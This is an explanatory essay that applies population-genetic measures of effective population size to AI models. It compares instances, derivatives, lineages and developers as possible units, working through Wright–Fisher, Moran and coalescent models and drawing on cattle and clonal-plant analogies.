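# Effective population size of AI systems when few lineages run in many copies

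## Background: copying, chance and the size of a population

Effective population size is a measure from population genetics, the mathematical study of how inherited variants spread and disappear. It is the size of an idealised population in which chance would have as much influence as it has in the real one, and it can be far smaller than the number of individuals alive. Geneticists use it because chance matters more in small populations. A slight advantage that reliably affects who leaves descendants among a million individuals has hardly any visible effect among ten.

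The same theory can describe AI systems, which people copy, modify and discard, but even the first input is hard to supply. Li and Bye (2026) estimated in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold in a single year. Yet all this activity relies on few distinct models. Hugging Face, a public repository, held more than three million models by 2026, but most of them derive from a few foundation models, as Gilestro (2026) points out in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*.

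Many results in population genetics contain N, the number of individuals. Using them to work out whether a slightly better or worse trait will spread through AI systems requires a value for N. One could argue for a hundred million or for five, and the two values lead to very different conclusions.

### Developers, models and running copies

A *developer* is an organisation that trains base models and decides which versions run. A *base model* is one that a developer trained from scratch, and a *derivative* is a model that someone made from another model. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Derivatives are usually made by fine-tuning (further training on new material), merging (combining the weights of two or more models) or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely so that the model needs fewer computing resources). *Economies of Open Intelligence*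 (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, counts a model as a derivative if it adapts another model's weights, but not if it reuses only the architecture or code.

A *lineage* is a base model and everything descended from it by copying or modification. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree more exactly, as one pretrained root and descendants that each have exactly one parent. A merged model breaks that rule because it has at least two parents, and it may belong to two lineages.

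An *instance* is one running copy of a model. The agents that Li and Bye count are continuously running sessions, and each session is an instance even if several sessions on a server share one stored set of weights. Lo and Zhao (2026), however, in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, define an instance as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. Under their definition, a large model counts as several instances, and population size rises with the amount of hardware. These definitions do not settle which unit N should count.

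### What makes AI systems an evolving population

A collection of things evolves by natural selection if its members vary, they pass on their differences, and those differences affect how many descendants they leave. This doesn't require DNA or an intention to reproduce.

AI systems meet the conditions through ordinary business decisions. When a developer deploys a model, it starts many instances with identical weights, so inheritance is about as faithful as it can be. Fine-tuning supplies variation, because it passes on most of a parent's structure with some changes. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, passes on behaviour but not weights. By the weights criterion, a model trained from scratch this way founds a new lineage, however closely it reproduces the other's behaviour. Retirement is the equivalent of death, since the developer stops running a model and its instances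 disappear together.

The number of copies a model leaves depends partly on how well it performs. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes how high benchmark scores lead to funding and deployment, and how heavy use leads to more descendants. Models vary in how many descendants they leave. For example, of the eighteen models that people made directly from IBM's Granite base, only two had descendants of their own.

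*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) states the conditions formally. Descendant models must inherit substantial structure from their parents and differ through inherited modifications, and a lineage's chance of further copying or reuse must rise with the whole trained model's success in deployment. Weight changes within a single training run do not count, because Dalla Riva treats them as the development of one organism. The fuller population theory needs stronger assumptions, which Dalla Riva finds more plausible in laboratory populations of tiny models than in commercial markets. In a market, engineers can change the objective, the tasks can shift quickly, and one model's success can depend on which other models are around.

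Laufer and colleagues offer some evidence of inheritance, since models from the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do. However, two fine-tuned siblings resemble each other more, on average, than a parent and its child. They suggest that mutations in this ecosystem are fast and strongly directed, as if many people were making the same changes independently. Their measure compares descriptive data such as licences, languages and task labels, so it is weaker evidence about how the models behave. Directed change differs from the textbook case, in which mutations arise without regard to their usefulness. It affects which new variants appear and how often, but chance still influences which of them leave copies, and the strength of that influence depends on population size.

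### Three models of a population

Suppose a population contains two types, A and B, and let *x* be the share of A. A type could be any heritable tendency, such as a habit of flattering users. *Drift* is change in *x* that happens because some individuals leave more copies by chance, rather than because either type has an advantage. Gilestro compares it to the way rare surnames vanish from small villages even though nothing selects against them.

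The *Wright–Fisher model* has a fixed size N and separate generations. Each member of the new generation takes its type from a randomly chosen member of the old one, and several may choose the same parent. The number of A individuals in the next generation is then the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability equal to A's current share:

$$X_{t+1} \sim \text{Binomial}(N, x_t)$$

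On average, the share stays the same. The standard deviation of its change in one generation is $\sqrt{x(1-x)/N}$, which shrinks as N grows. Giving the better type a higher chance in each draw adds selection to the model.

Gilestro used this model to describe AI systems that developers retrain on the output of earlier versions. The "individuals" are the *n* training samples that a child model receives from its parent. Gilestro measures variety by the probability that two random samples differ, which pure drift multiplies by an average of $1-1/n$ each generation. In an experiment with a small image-generating network that trained only on its own output, thirty kinds of image fell to one within fifteen generations. Drift was only part of the cause, because the network also concentrates on its most common outputs and so loses variety faster than sampling alone would predict. Networks that generate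 sequences lost variety more slowly than sampling alone would predict. The population size N in these experiments is the number of training samples, not the number of models or running copies.

In the *Moran process* replacement happens one individual at a time. At each step one randomly chosen individual makes a copy of itself and one randomly chosen individual disappears, so the population keeps its size. If neither type has an advantage, the number of A individuals is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one:

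$$P(+1) = P(-1) = x(1-x)$$

About N steps make up a generation. The model describes a data centre with room for a fixed number of sessions fairly well, provided that each new session copies the type of a random one already running.

The *replicator equation* leaves chance out altogether. It describes an infinite population in which a type's share grows in proportion to the difference between its own rate of copying, $f_A$, and the average rate, $\bar f$:

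$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,(f_A - \bar f)$$

The replicator equation does not include the population size N, and the same starting point always leads to the same outcome. Current work on AI evolution often makes a similar simplification. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, for example, Lo and Zhao (2026) assume that lineages are so large that each lineage's share is multiplied every generation by exactly the ratio of its own growth to the population's average growth. The randomness in their model comes from an environment that every individual shares, while the luck of individual copying averages out. The Moran process approaches a version of the replicator equation as N grows, under conditions that AI systems may or may not meet.

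### Drift in populations of 10 and 10,000

If A and B each start with half of the population and neither has an advantage, the replicator equation keeps their shares at one half forever. In a Wright–Fisher population of 10, A still has exactly half after one generation only about a quarter of the time, and about one time in nine it has at most two individuals or at least eight. With 10,000 individuals, the typical deviation after one generation is half a percentage point, and A's share falls below 48% or rises above 52% about once in 16,000 tries.

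The gap widens over the generations. After ten generations, the typical deviation is still only 1.6 percentage points in the large population, but about 40 points in the small one, where one type has vanished in roughly half of all runs.

*Fixation* is the complete takeover of a population by one type. Without new variation or arrivals from outside, it is permanent because no copy of the other type remains. When two types start with equal shares, fixation by chance takes about thirteen generations on average in a population of 10 and nearly 14,000 in a population of 10,000. Lo and Zhao take an AI generation to be one cycle of training and deployment, lasting between three months and a year. At that rate, fixation would take three to thirteen years in the smaller population and thousands of years in the larger one, far longer than anyone should expect the present arrangements to last.

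### When an advantage outweighs luck

If a single new individual of neutral type A appears among N − 1 individuals of type B, A's probability of fixation is exactly 1/N. This is because everyone alive will eventually descend from just one member of today's population, and if no member has an advantage, each is equally likely to be that ancestor. By the same argument, a neutral type that starts with *k* individuals has a fixation probability of *k*/N.

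Suppose next that A has an advantage *s*, meaning that it leaves 1 + *s* copies for every copy that B leaves. In the Moran process the newcomer's probability of fixation becomes

$$\rho = \frac{1 - 1/(1+s)}{1 - 1/(1+s)^N}$$

The table gives this probability for a newcomer with a 1% disadvantage, no advantage, or a 1% advantage.

| Population size N | *s* = −1% | *s* = 0 | *s* = +1% |
|---|---|---|---|
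| 10 | 9.6% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 0.58% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.01% | 0.99% |

With ten individuals, the three cases are almost the same, and a slightly harmful newcomer takes over nearly as often as a slightly useful one. With 10,000, the useful newcomer is about a hundred times as likely to take over as a neutral one, and the harmful one has practically no chance. Even in a large population, a newcomer with a 1% advantage still dies out 99 times in 100, usually while it is rare. A larger population improves its chances once it has become common. If A starts as half the population with the same 1% advantage, it takes over about 51% of the time when N is 10 and practically always when N is 10,000.

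The boundary between the two regimes lies at an advantage of about 1/N. Drift takes on the order of N generations to carry a type from a middling share to fixation or loss, and in that time an advantage *s* adds up to about N × *s*. If that product is far below 1, chance decides the outcome before the advantage can add up to much. If it is far above 1, the advantage has time to affect the outcome. So *s* matters only when it is well above 1/N, and a disadvantage must be equally large to reliably eliminate a type.

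For AI systems, the threshold depends heavily on the choice of N. If N is five, an advantage must be well above 20% to matter much. A 5% advantage raises a newcomer's chance of fixation only from 20% to about 22%. But an advantage of one part in a million makes fixation a hundred times as likely as it would be with no advantage if N is a hundred million.

The formulas assume that the population's size is constant, that members of the same type have the same expected number of offspring, and that one member's number of offspring affects another's only because the total is fixed. Almost no real population meets these assumptions, so geneticists replace the headcount, N, in the formulas with the effective population size, Ne.

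## What effective population size means

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced effective size in 1931 to account for the large differences in how many surviving offspring parents leave. He compared real populations with ideal ones by how fast they lose genetic variety. Mergeay, Gargiulo and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring*, describe an early use of the measure on a breed of nearly 700 horses. Wright put the breed's effective size at about two dozen, mainly because a few popular stallions fathered so many of the foals.

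Later versions follow the same method. A geneticist measures some effect of drift in the real population, works out how large a Wright–Fisher population would have to be to show the same effect, and reports that size as Ne. But drift has more than one effect. A single N predicts them all in a Wright–Fisher population, but in other populations each effect can correspond to a different size, as Platt, Weber and Liberles (2018) point out in *Protein evolution depends on multiple distinct population size parameters*. A figure for Ne on its own is therefore ambiguous. Mergeay and colleagues complain that biologists often don't specify which version they mean, and that even specialists get confused.

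The definitions below assume single-parent inheritance, which geneticists call haploid. This assumption fits copying and fine-tuning but not merging. Formulas for animals often contain an extra factor of 2 because each animal carries two copies of every gene.

### Shared parents and random changes in share

The *inbreeding size* is one divided by the chance that two randomly chosen offspring have the same parent. In a Wright–Fisher population of N individuals, that chance is 1/N. So if two offspring in a real population share a parent one time in 50, the inbreeding size is 50, however many individuals there are. The name refers to animals that inherit the same ancestral gene from both parents, but the definition requires only a shared parent.

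The *variance size* is defined by the random change in a type's share, $x$, over one generation. It is the $N$ for which the Wright–Fisher variance of this change, $x(1-x)/N$, equals the variance in the real population. Hössjer (2014), in *On the eigenvalue effective size of structured populations*, credits James Crow with first distinguishing it from the inbreeding size.

Both depend on how unevenly parents reproduce. Suppose that N parents leave $\bar k$ offspring each on average, and that σ² is the variance in offspring number among them. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, derive

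$$N_e^{\text{inbreeding}} = \frac{N\bar k - 1}{\bar k - 1 + \sigma^2/\bar k} \qquad\qquad N_e^{\text{variance}} = \frac{(N-1)\,\bar k}{\sigma^2/\bar k}$$

The first formula comes from counting pairs of offspring that share a parent. A parent with *k* offspring accounts for *k*(*k* − 1)/2 such pairs, so a family ten times as large contributes roughly a hundred times as many. Unequal family sizes therefore raise the chance that two offspring share a parent. The second formula contains σ² for a different reason. If neither type has an advantage, it is a matter of chance whether the parents of the largest families are type A or type B, and this can change A's share more when family sizes vary more.

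If the population stays the same size, $\bar k$ is 1. The first denominator shrinks to σ², the first numerator to N − 1, and the second formula simplifies in the same way, so both become

$$N_e = \frac{N-1}{\sigma^2}$$

In a Wright–Fisher population, the variance in offspring number, σ², is 1 − 1/N, just below 1, and Ne equals N. With 1,000 individuals and a variance of 10, Ne is about 100. If a single parent leaves all N offspring, the variance is N − 1 and Ne is exactly 1.

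At the other extreme, every individual leaves exactly one offspring. Then σ² is zero, no share changes, and Ne is infinite. This case is quite realistic for AI systems. If a data centre runs a hundred thousand sessions and replaces each finished one with another session of the same model, every model's share stays constant until someone changes the allocation. The shares do not drift as they would in a population of a hundred thousand animals. Any drift must come from the decisions that change the allocation, which are far fewer than the sessions.

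The variance in offspring number also depends on the trait. In human culture, people copy a fashion from one group and a craft technique from another, and Deffner and colleagues stress that two traits in the same population can have different effective sizes. The same could be true of AI. A habit in a model's weights spreads when someone copies the weights, while a habit from a popular fine-tuning dataset spreads when someone uses the dataset. The two habits therefore have different "parents", whose offspring numbers vary differently.

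### Two models with two million copies

The two definitions separate when the population grows or shrinks. Suppose that there are two models, one of type A and one of type B, and that people start two million copies, each equally likely to come from either model. Here N is 2 and $\bar k$ is a million. The number of copies of A varies like the number of heads in two million coin tosses, which gives σ² an expected value of 500,000 and makes σ²/$\bar k$ one half. The formulas then give

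$$N_e^{\text{inbreeding}} = \frac{2{,}000{,}000 - 1}{1{,}000{,}000 - 1 + 0.5} = 2 \qquad\qquad N_e^{\text{variance}} = \frac{1 \times 1{,}000{,}000}{0.5} = 2{,}000{,}000$$

Both answers are right. Two randomly chosen copies come from the same model half the time, as they would if an ideal population had two parents. Yet A's share hardly moves. Its standard deviation is 0.035 percentage points, and it ends up between 49.9% and 50.1% more than 99% of the time. The first figure is useful for finding how many separate origins the copies have, and the second for checking whether luck could have carried A from 50% to 60%. Here, we can rule luck out.

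The result reverses when the population shrinks. Suppose a developer picks two of the two million copies at random as starting points for new models. The chance of picking the same copy twice is one in two million, so the inbreeding size is two million. But A's share after the choice can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the variance size is 2. In general, the inbreeding size reflects the number of parents and the variance size reflects the number of offspring. Waples (2024) notes in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* that the variance size is therefore larger than the inbreeding size in growing populations and smaller in declining ones. Li estimated 4.6-fold yearly growth in computing capacity. If the number of AI instances grew by the same factor in one generation, and each instance came from a random parent, the variance size would be about 4.6 times the inbreeding size.

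Very unequal reproduction can make the inbreeding and variance sizes similar again, even while the population is growing. Waples calculates the inbreeding size for ten parents with 75 offspring in total, divided among the parents in different ways. The table gives three of these cases and adds the variance size, calculated from the formula above.

| Offspring of the ten parents | Inbreeding size | Variance size |
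|---|---|---|
| Five leave 10 each, five leave 5 each | 10.1 | 81 |
| Five leave 15 each, five leave none | 5.3 | 9 |
| One leaves 50, one leaves 25, eight leave none | 1.8 | 2.0 |

In the last case the population has grown more than sevenfold, but the extra offspring don't make the shares any steadier, because they all came from two parents chosen at random.

In the example with two models, Ne is easily confused with the *effective number of lineages*, which is one divided by the chance that two randomly chosen instances share a lineage. If each of the two models is a separate base model, that number is 2 as well. Suppose that in the next generation, two million new instances each copy a randomly chosen old one. The inbreeding size for this generation is two million, because hardly any pairs of new instances copied the same old one. The effective number of lineages is still 2, because it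 measures how concentrated the population is at present, whereas Ne measures how strongly chance acts on it. Neither number gives the number of independent draws, which depends on how closely the instances' behaviour correlates.

### Long-run loss of variety

Inbreeding and variance sizes can change with every generation. The *eigenvalue size*, which Warren Ewens put into its modern form, applies to a population that reproduces under the same rules for a long time. It is based on a table, called a transition matrix, with a row and a column for every possible number of A individuals, from 0 to N. Each cell holds the probability of going from the row's number to the column's number in one generation. The matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which certain patterns of probability shrink each generation.

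Two of the eigenvalues equal 1, because a population that has lost A or fixed A stays that way. The largest of the others, λ, governs how long A and B coexist. After enough generations, the probability that both types are still present falls by the factor λ each time. For a Wright–Fisher population λ is 1 − 1/N, so the eigenvalue size of any other population is

$$N_e^{\text{eigenvalue}} = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

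If the chance that both types survive falls by 2% per generation in the long run, the eigenvalue effective size is 50. Hössjer gives the two-parent version of the formula, which has a 2 in the denominator.

In the Moran process, the eigenvalue size is only about half the headcount. Each step multiplies the expected variety by 1 − 2/N², so the N steps of a generation multiply it by about 1 − 2/N. The effective size is smaller because lifespans vary randomly, which raises the variance in lifetime offspring from about 1 to about 2. A data centre with 10,000 sessions that followed the Moran rules would therefore drift about as fast as a Wright–Fisher population of 5,000.

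In a simple population of constant size whose members are interchangeable, the inbreeding, variance and eigenvalue sizes are equal. Hössjer attributes this result to Ewens, who also showed that the eigenvalue size can differ from the other two when there are two sexes. The eigenvalue size is probably the least useful of the three for AI systems at present, because it describes a rate that emerges only after many generations under fixed rules, and developers change how they release, copy and retire models much sooner than that.

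### The time scale of the family tree

The fourth version comes from tracing the ancestry of a sample of individuals backwards, one generation at a time. When two lines of descent reach a common ancestor, they merge, which geneticists call *coalescence*. In a Wright–Fisher population, two lines merge in any given generation with probability 1/N, so they take N generations to merge on average. With *k* lines, *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs could merge, so the average wait for the first merger is shorter by that factor.

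In 1982 John Kingman proved that the family tree of such a sample approaches a particular random tree as N grows. In *Kingman's coalescent*, as geneticists call it, only two lines merge at a time and every pair is equally likely to be next. Many populations that break the Wright–Fisher rules still produce this tree, only faster or slower. If the tree forms *c* times as fast as it would in a Wright–Fisher population of the same size, the *coalescent size* is

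$$N_e^{\text{coalescent}} = \frac{N}{c}$$

Effective population size (Ne) is the average number of generations back to the common ancestor of two individuals, as Wakeley (2020) explains in *Developments in coalescent theory from single loci to chromosomes*. For a sample of *n* individuals, the average time back to the ancestor of all of them is 2Ne(1 − 1/*n*) generations. If Ne is 100, ten individuals have their common ancestor about 180 generations back on average, and the last two lines take 100 of those generations to merge.

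Sjödin, Kaj and colleagues (2005), in *On the meaning and existence of an effective population size*, argued that the coalescent size has the best claim to be called *the* effective size. If a population has a coalescent size Ne, the ancestry of any sample looks as it would in a Wright–Fisher population of size Ne, and so does every statistic that depends on ancestry. An inbreeding size only guarantees that the population resembles a Wright–Fisher population in one respect.

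In *Extensions of the coalescent effective population size*, Wakeley and Sargsyan (2009) proposed expressing the coalescent size through mutations, so that one can compare it with data. If each line picks up *u* mutations per generation, two lines that split Ne generations ago differ by 2Ne*u* mutations on average, so one can estimate Ne by counting the differences. They also proposed dropping the requirement that Ne must double whenever N doubles. They warned that genetic data may fit Kingman's coalescent reasonably well even where, mathematically, no coalescent size exists. In principle, one could count differences between the weights of related models in the same way, but the method needs changes to accumulate at a steady rate. Laufer and colleagues inferred fast, strongly directed changes on Hugging Face, which make a steady rate doubtful.

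### When one number can summarise the tree

Whether a coalescent size exists depends mostly on how quickly the population size changes compared with how quickly lines merge. Sjödin and colleagues considered populations whose size changes at random. If the size changes many times while two lines are waiting to merge, the changes average out and a single Ne describes the whole tree. This Ne is an average dominated by the small sizes. If the size changes so slowly that all the lines merge first, the present size can serve as Ne. If the size changes about as often as lines merge, no constant can replace N, because lines merge quickly while the population is small and slowly while it is large, and no single rate reproduces the shape of the resulting tree.

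They simulated a population that jumped between 1,000 and 10,000 individuals, with the same probability of a jump in either direction, and applied a standard statistical test for departures from the Wright–Fisher pattern. Departures appeared when the probability of a jump was between about one in 100,000 and one in 100 per generation. That range extends a factor of ten beyond 1/10,000 and 1/1,000, the rates at which two lines merge in the large and the small population. Their rule of thumb is that an effective size is a safe assumption when the population changes size at least ten times faster or slower than lines merge.

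Division into groups works similarly. If lines of descent move between groups much faster than they merge, the groups behave as one population. If movement is slow, members of the same group have recent common ancestors, while members of different groups have very distant ones. Platt and colleagues describe the resulting tree as having too many short outer branches and overly long inner ones. Rescaling time to correct one of these distortions would worsen the other.

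A population with a complicated life history can still have a coalescent effective size. Pacific salmon spawn once, at three, four or five years old, and then die, so several generations are alive together. Cenik and Wakeley (2010), in *Pacific Salmon and the Coalescent Effective Population Size*, proved that a model of this life cycle has one. A line of descent passes through all the age groups within a few years, whereas two lines take on the order of N years to merge, so the effects of age average out. By the same reasoning, a population of AI systems may still have a coalescent effective size when a developer runs models of several ages at once.

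Two other features of AI systems matter more, and together they mean that the full set of running instances has no coalescent size. Base models that developers train separately have no common ancestor by the weights criterion, so their lines of descent never merge. Within a lineage, all the sessions of one model merge at once, at the stored weights from which they started, whereas Kingman's coalescent requires lines to merge two at a time. Kingman's coalescent fails in the same way for any species where one parent can produce a large fraction of a generation, though the inbreeding size may still exist there.

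One could instead count models as individuals and treat each developer's new base model as the child of its last one. If that gives an Ne of about five, two lines would take about five generations to merge. That is fifteen months to five years on Lo and Zhao's estimate of a generation, which is too long because computing capacity multiplies several times over in such a period. Five is also too small for the mathematics, which assumes that lines merge one pair at a time. Tracing all the members of a Wright–Fisher population of five back one generation gives more than one merger 58% of the time. An inbreeding or variance size for a stated generation would still be meaningful, but only for that generation.

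### What still depends on the headcount

Even where Ne is well defined, it does not replace N everywhere. A newcomer starts as one individual among N, so its initial share is 1/N whatever the effective size may be. Platt and colleagues give the standard approximation for its chance of fixation in a two-parent species. For single-parent inheritance and a small advantage *s*, it becomes

$$\rho \approx \frac{1-e^{-2N_e s/N}}{1-e^{-2N_e s}}$$

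A newcomer with no advantage still has a 1/N chance of taking over, but the effective size strongly affects how much an advantage helps. In a population of a million with an Ne of a million, a newcomer with a 1% advantage takes over about 2% of the time, nearly 20,000 times as often as a neutral one. If Ne is only 100, the same newcomer takes over about 2.3 times in a million, little more than twice as often as a neutral one. A newcomer with a 1% disadvantage then takes over about a third as often as a neutral one, whereas it would have practically no chance if Ne were a million. An advantage therefore has to exceed about 1/Ne, not 1/N, to make much difference.

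The supply of new variants also depends on headcount. If every birth carries the same small risk of a mutation, a population twice as large produces twice as many mutants. Platt and colleagues point out that this often cancels out, because if two populations have the same Ne, the one with twice the headcount gets twice as many new variants of small effect, but each is half as likely to become fixed. Headcount still matters if some variants have very large effects, because the larger population is more likely to produce one. Mergeay (2024) argues more generally, in *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size*, that predicting how a population evolves requires both Ne and headcount. For AI systems, the relevant headcount is probably the number of times someone modifies a model, since starting another session leaves the weights unchanged.

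### Measured ratios in animals and plants

Effective sizes in nature are usually smaller than headcounts, and the ratio of the two (Ne/N) varies over several orders of magnitude. Waples cites three broad surveys with typical values of 0.35, 0.23 and 0.24. Deffner and colleagues cite another in which the ratio ranged from 0.19 in a pine to 3.69 in a mosquito. Livestock breeds have much lower ratios. *Framework for assessing genetic variation in livestock* gives a median of 0.03 for more than 500 breeds, compared with a rule of thumb of 0.10 for wild species.

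| Population | Ne/N |
|---|---|
| Mosquito species with the highest ratio | 3.69 |
| Birds | 0.48 |
| Pine species with the lowest ratio in the same survey as the mosquito | 0.19 |
| Invertebrates | 0.09 |
| Livestock breeds | 0.03 |
| Normande cattle | 0.0002 |
| Montbéliarde cattle | 0.0001 |
| French Holstein cattle | 0.00003 |
| Humans | about 0.000001 |

The human ratio is an effective size of about 10,000 divided by a population of almost eight billion, and it probably reflects small populations in the distant past. A ratio can exceed 1 when families are more equal in size than random reproduction would make them. But in a two-parent species of constant size, equal families can raise the ratio only to about 2, so the mosquito's 3.69 must have some other cause.

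Such ratios require some caution. Waples counts only adults in N, because including the young can greatly lower the ratio in species that lose most of their offspring early. Ne and N must also refer to the same period and group. Palstra and Fraser (2012), in *Effective/census population size ratio estimation*, checked 508 published estimates meant to relate Ne to N and found that only 160 did so correctly.

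Mistakes of that kind can't account for the cattle. Leroy, Mary-Huard and colleagues (2013), in *Methods to estimate effective population size using pedigree data*, analysed the family records of 2,122,041 Holstein females in France and obtained effective sizes of 91 and 93 from two of their methods. They attribute the gap to artificial insemination, which allows a small number of bulls to father thousands of calves each. Every calf gets half its genes from its father, so a shortage of fathers limits Ne however many mothers there are. Wright's formula for M breeding males and F breeding females is

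$$N_e = \frac{4MF}{M+F}$$

With ten bulls and a million cows it gives 40, and no number of additional cows would raise that figure noticeably.

In the 1990s the effective size of the Canadian Holstein herd fell to 33, which *Characterization of the genetic pool of the Canadienne dairy cattle breed* attributes mainly to one bull, Hanoverhill Starbuck, who had sired more than 200,000 daughters. It recovered to 114 between 2000 and 2007, after breeders had begun to use a wider range of bulls. Italian breeders did not yet manage relatedness in this way, and *Genetic Diversity in the Italian Holstein Dairy Cattle* puts the effective size of their herd at 49 in the same years. The difference came from how breeders chose bulls and had little to do with how many cows they kept.

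Wright's formula still overestimates the effective size of cattle breeds, because it assumes that all bulls have the same chance of leaving offspring. Leroy and colleagues found that it gave an average effective size of 21,648 for twenty cattle breeds. A method that used the measured variance in offspring number gave 934, and four methods that tracked relatedness through pedigrees gave between 91 and 245. Counting the models on Hugging Face to estimate the effective size of AI systems would repeat the error of counting bulls, because it would include models without descendants, such as most of Granite's direct derivatives.

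## What to count: instances, derivatives, lineages or developers

Cattle breeders agree on what counts as an individual, but for AI systems, N could be the number of running instances, models or developers, and these counts differ by many orders of magnitude. Botanists have long had a similar problem, because many plants spread by copying themselves.

### One dandelion or many

The hundreds or thousands of trees in a stand of quaking aspen may all grow from one root system. In 1977 the botanist John Harper introduced two words for such cases. A *ramet* is a single plant or stem that grew out of another one, and a *genet* is everything that has grown from one fertilised seed. Every Red Delicious apple tree is a ramet of a genet that began as one tree in Iowa.

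In the same year the ecologist Daniel Janzen asked what a dandelion is. Dandelions can make seeds without fertilisation, so those seedlings are copies of the mother plant. Janzen concluded that all the plants in a clone make up a single individual, like a large tree without a trunk, and that each new plant is growth rather than offspring. By the same reasoning, all the running instances of one model are a single individual, and starting another million makes that individual larger without adding new ones.

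The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, objects that Janzen's rule can't hold in general. If offspring must differ genetically from their parents, a bacterium that divides without mutating has not reproduced. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, imagines two strains of bacteria in a dish, one of which spreads because it can cope with a toxin. This is plainly natural selection, yet under Janzen's rule there would be no births to count. Godfrey-Smith answers that exact duplicates are still separate things that can be counted.

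An important difference between the bacteria and AI instances is that each bacterium divides or dies on its own, whereas people or their software start even a million instances of a model from the same stored weights. So whether one copy can multiply without the others matters more than whether the copies are identical.

Clarke (2012), in *Plant individuality*, describes how the dispute affects measurements of fitness. Botanists who count genets treat new ramets as growth, which they use to predict how many seeds the genet will produce. Botanists who count ramets treat each new one as an offspring. The two methods give very different results for plants that never set seed. The invasive waterweed *Hydrilla* is all female in Florida, so a strict genet-counter must give it a fitness of zero even though it chokes waterways throughout the state.

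Clarke proposes counting at the level where heritable differences in success can arise. In some species, connected ramets share nutrients in a way that gives weak ones extra help, which evens out their success and makes the connected group the better unit to count. In goldenrods, large ramets receive more than small ones, which widens the differences and favours counting ramets. The right level can vary between species and environments, and sometimes several levels count at once. AI developers can create either situation. If a developer reserves a fixed number of servers for each of its models, a better model gets no extra copies, but if it moves servers to the busiest model, small differences in quality can turn into large differences in the number of copies.

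### Three tests for a unit

Godfrey-Smith applies the conditions for natural selection to any proposed unit. Combining them with Clarke's point about independence and with the assumptions of the Wright–Fisher model gives three tests for what N should count:

1. Heritability: the unit has the trait, and copies of the unit have it too.
2. Independence: someone can copy or remove one unit without copying or removing the others.
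3. Interchangeability: apart from the trait, nothing known in advance gives one unit better prospects than another.

Units can be interchangeable even if one leaves no offspring and another leaves ten thousand, as long as the difference is due to chance. Such differences raise the variance in offspring number, σ², which the formulas for Ne take into account. The formulas give wrong results when the headcount includes units that never had a chance of leaving offspring.

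### Instances

Instances perform the tasks, and they are what people usually mean when they talk about millions of AIs. Lo and Zhao give probably the best argument for counting them, which is that instances attract revenue and attention that support more instances in the next cycle, so those that attract more leave more successors. Data centres do the copying, but this doesn't undermine the argument. Viruses and genes also depend on outside machinery to reproduce, and Godfrey-Smith counts them as "scaffolded reproducers" that evolve as other reproducers do.

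The problem with counting instances is that people rarely copy a running one. They start a new session from the stored weights, and it starts just as it would have if the earlier session had never run. In this respect, instances are like worker bees and the stored weights are like the queen. What happens in a session isn't passed on unless someone saves it.

Instances are also less independent than they look. A user can close one session without affecting another, but a developer that retires a model removes every hosted instance of it, and an update can change them all at once. Instances of the same model are highly interchangeable, but instances of different models are much less so, since a large model needs far more hardware per session than a small one. Lo and Zhao's units of computing power correct for size, but they divide a large model into several "individuals" that can only start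 and stop together. For a trait in the weights, counting instances makes N far too large.

### Derivatives

A derivative does better on heritability because it is a stored model that people can copy or modify again. It can also be quite independent. If a developer deletes the parent from Hugging Face, a downloaded derivative still works, just as a young strawberry plant survives when the runner connecting it to its parent breaks. Of the four candidates, derivatives resemble ramets most closely.

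The weak point in counting models is the assumption that they are interchangeable. Hugging Face had 1.88 million models by August 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* leaves out those with fewer than 200 downloads, which removes more than half of the models but only 2.4% of the downloads. Some models are also predictably unlikely to have descendants. Laufer and colleagues mapped direct derivatives of IBM's Granite model, including thirteen quantisations, none of which had descendants. People make quantised models mainly to run them cheaply, so including them in a count of potential parents would inflate it.

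It is also unclear how different two models must be to count as different types. Loxdale (2003), in *Rapid changes in clonal lines*, suggests that whether two aphids belong to the same clone may depend on how many genetic markers one examines, and that with enough markers every individual might be unique. Similarly, comparing weights will distinguish almost any two fine-tuned models, while a test for one particular habit may find no difference between a hundred of them. In a study of how that habit drifts, those hundred models count as a hundred individuals of the same type.

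Derivatives inside a company are less independent than public ones. The developer may produce hundreds of versions during training and testing, but it chooses which few to serve.

### Lineages

A lineage corresponds roughly to a genet. The case for counting lineages is that a flaw in a base model can reach everything descended from it, so two models from one lineage are less separate than they look. This is a good reason to measure how concentrated AI use is, but it doesn't make lineages suitable as the individuals in a model of drift.

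A lineage often has more than one version of a trait. Fine-tuning can remove a habit from one branch and leave it in another. Clarke describes the same problem in trees whose branches carry different mutations. A botanist who assigns one genotype to the whole tree will misjudge how many of its seeds carry a given mutation.

The number of lineages also grows without any lineage having offspring, because a new base model has no parent lineage. One can record when lineages begin and end, but the number of offspring per lineage is meaningless, and so is an Ne based on it.

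Treating each developer's new base model as the child of its last one only partly solves this. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes reproduction from metamorphosis, in which one individual turns into one other, as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. If every parent has at most one successor, some can do better than others only when the others disappear, so the population can only shrink. Five developers that each replace their main model every year are closer to five caterpillars than to a breeding population. A trait can multiply only if it passes from one developer's models to another's, perhaps through distillation or a published training method.

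### Developers

A developer may keep the same policy, such as its rules on safety testing or its practice of training models on user ratings, through several generations of models. Other companies can copy the policy, and one company can usually drop it while the others keep it. Developers also make many of the decisions that change the shares of different models. If chance affects one of those decisions, it affects millions of instances at once.

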